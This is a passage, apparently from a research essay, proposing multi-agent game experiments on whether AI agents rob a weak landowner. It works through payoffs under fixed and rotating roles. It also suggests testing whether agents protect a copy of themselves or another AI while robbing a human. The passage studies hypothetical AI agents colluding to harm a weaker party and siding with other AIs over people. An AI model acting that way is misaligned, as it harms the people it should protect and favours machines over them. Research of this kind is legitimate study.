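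Changing the roles would show whether the risk of being robbed next deters agents from robbing. Suppose robbery destroys half of what the robbers take, so A and B get 3.25 points each if they rob C, the landowner, together and 3 each if they leave C alone. If the roles never change, selfish agents should rob. If the game reassigns all three roles at random every round, each agent can expect to be the landowner a third of the time. It then averages 2.33 points a round if everyone respects the landowner's property and 2.17 if the strong always rob, so patient agents have a reason to protect whoever is weak. An experiment could start with random roles and gradually make strong agents less likely to become the landowner, to see when the protection stops.

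The results would be hard to interpret if the models spared C only because their developers had trained them to be kind. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more in the first round than versions without that training, so it would be worth testing both kinds. The prompts could also describe C as a human, as an outdated AI or as a copy of A. If A and B protected the copy but robbed the human even though the payoffs were the same, they would be making the distinction between AIs and people that Assadi hopes will stay blurred.
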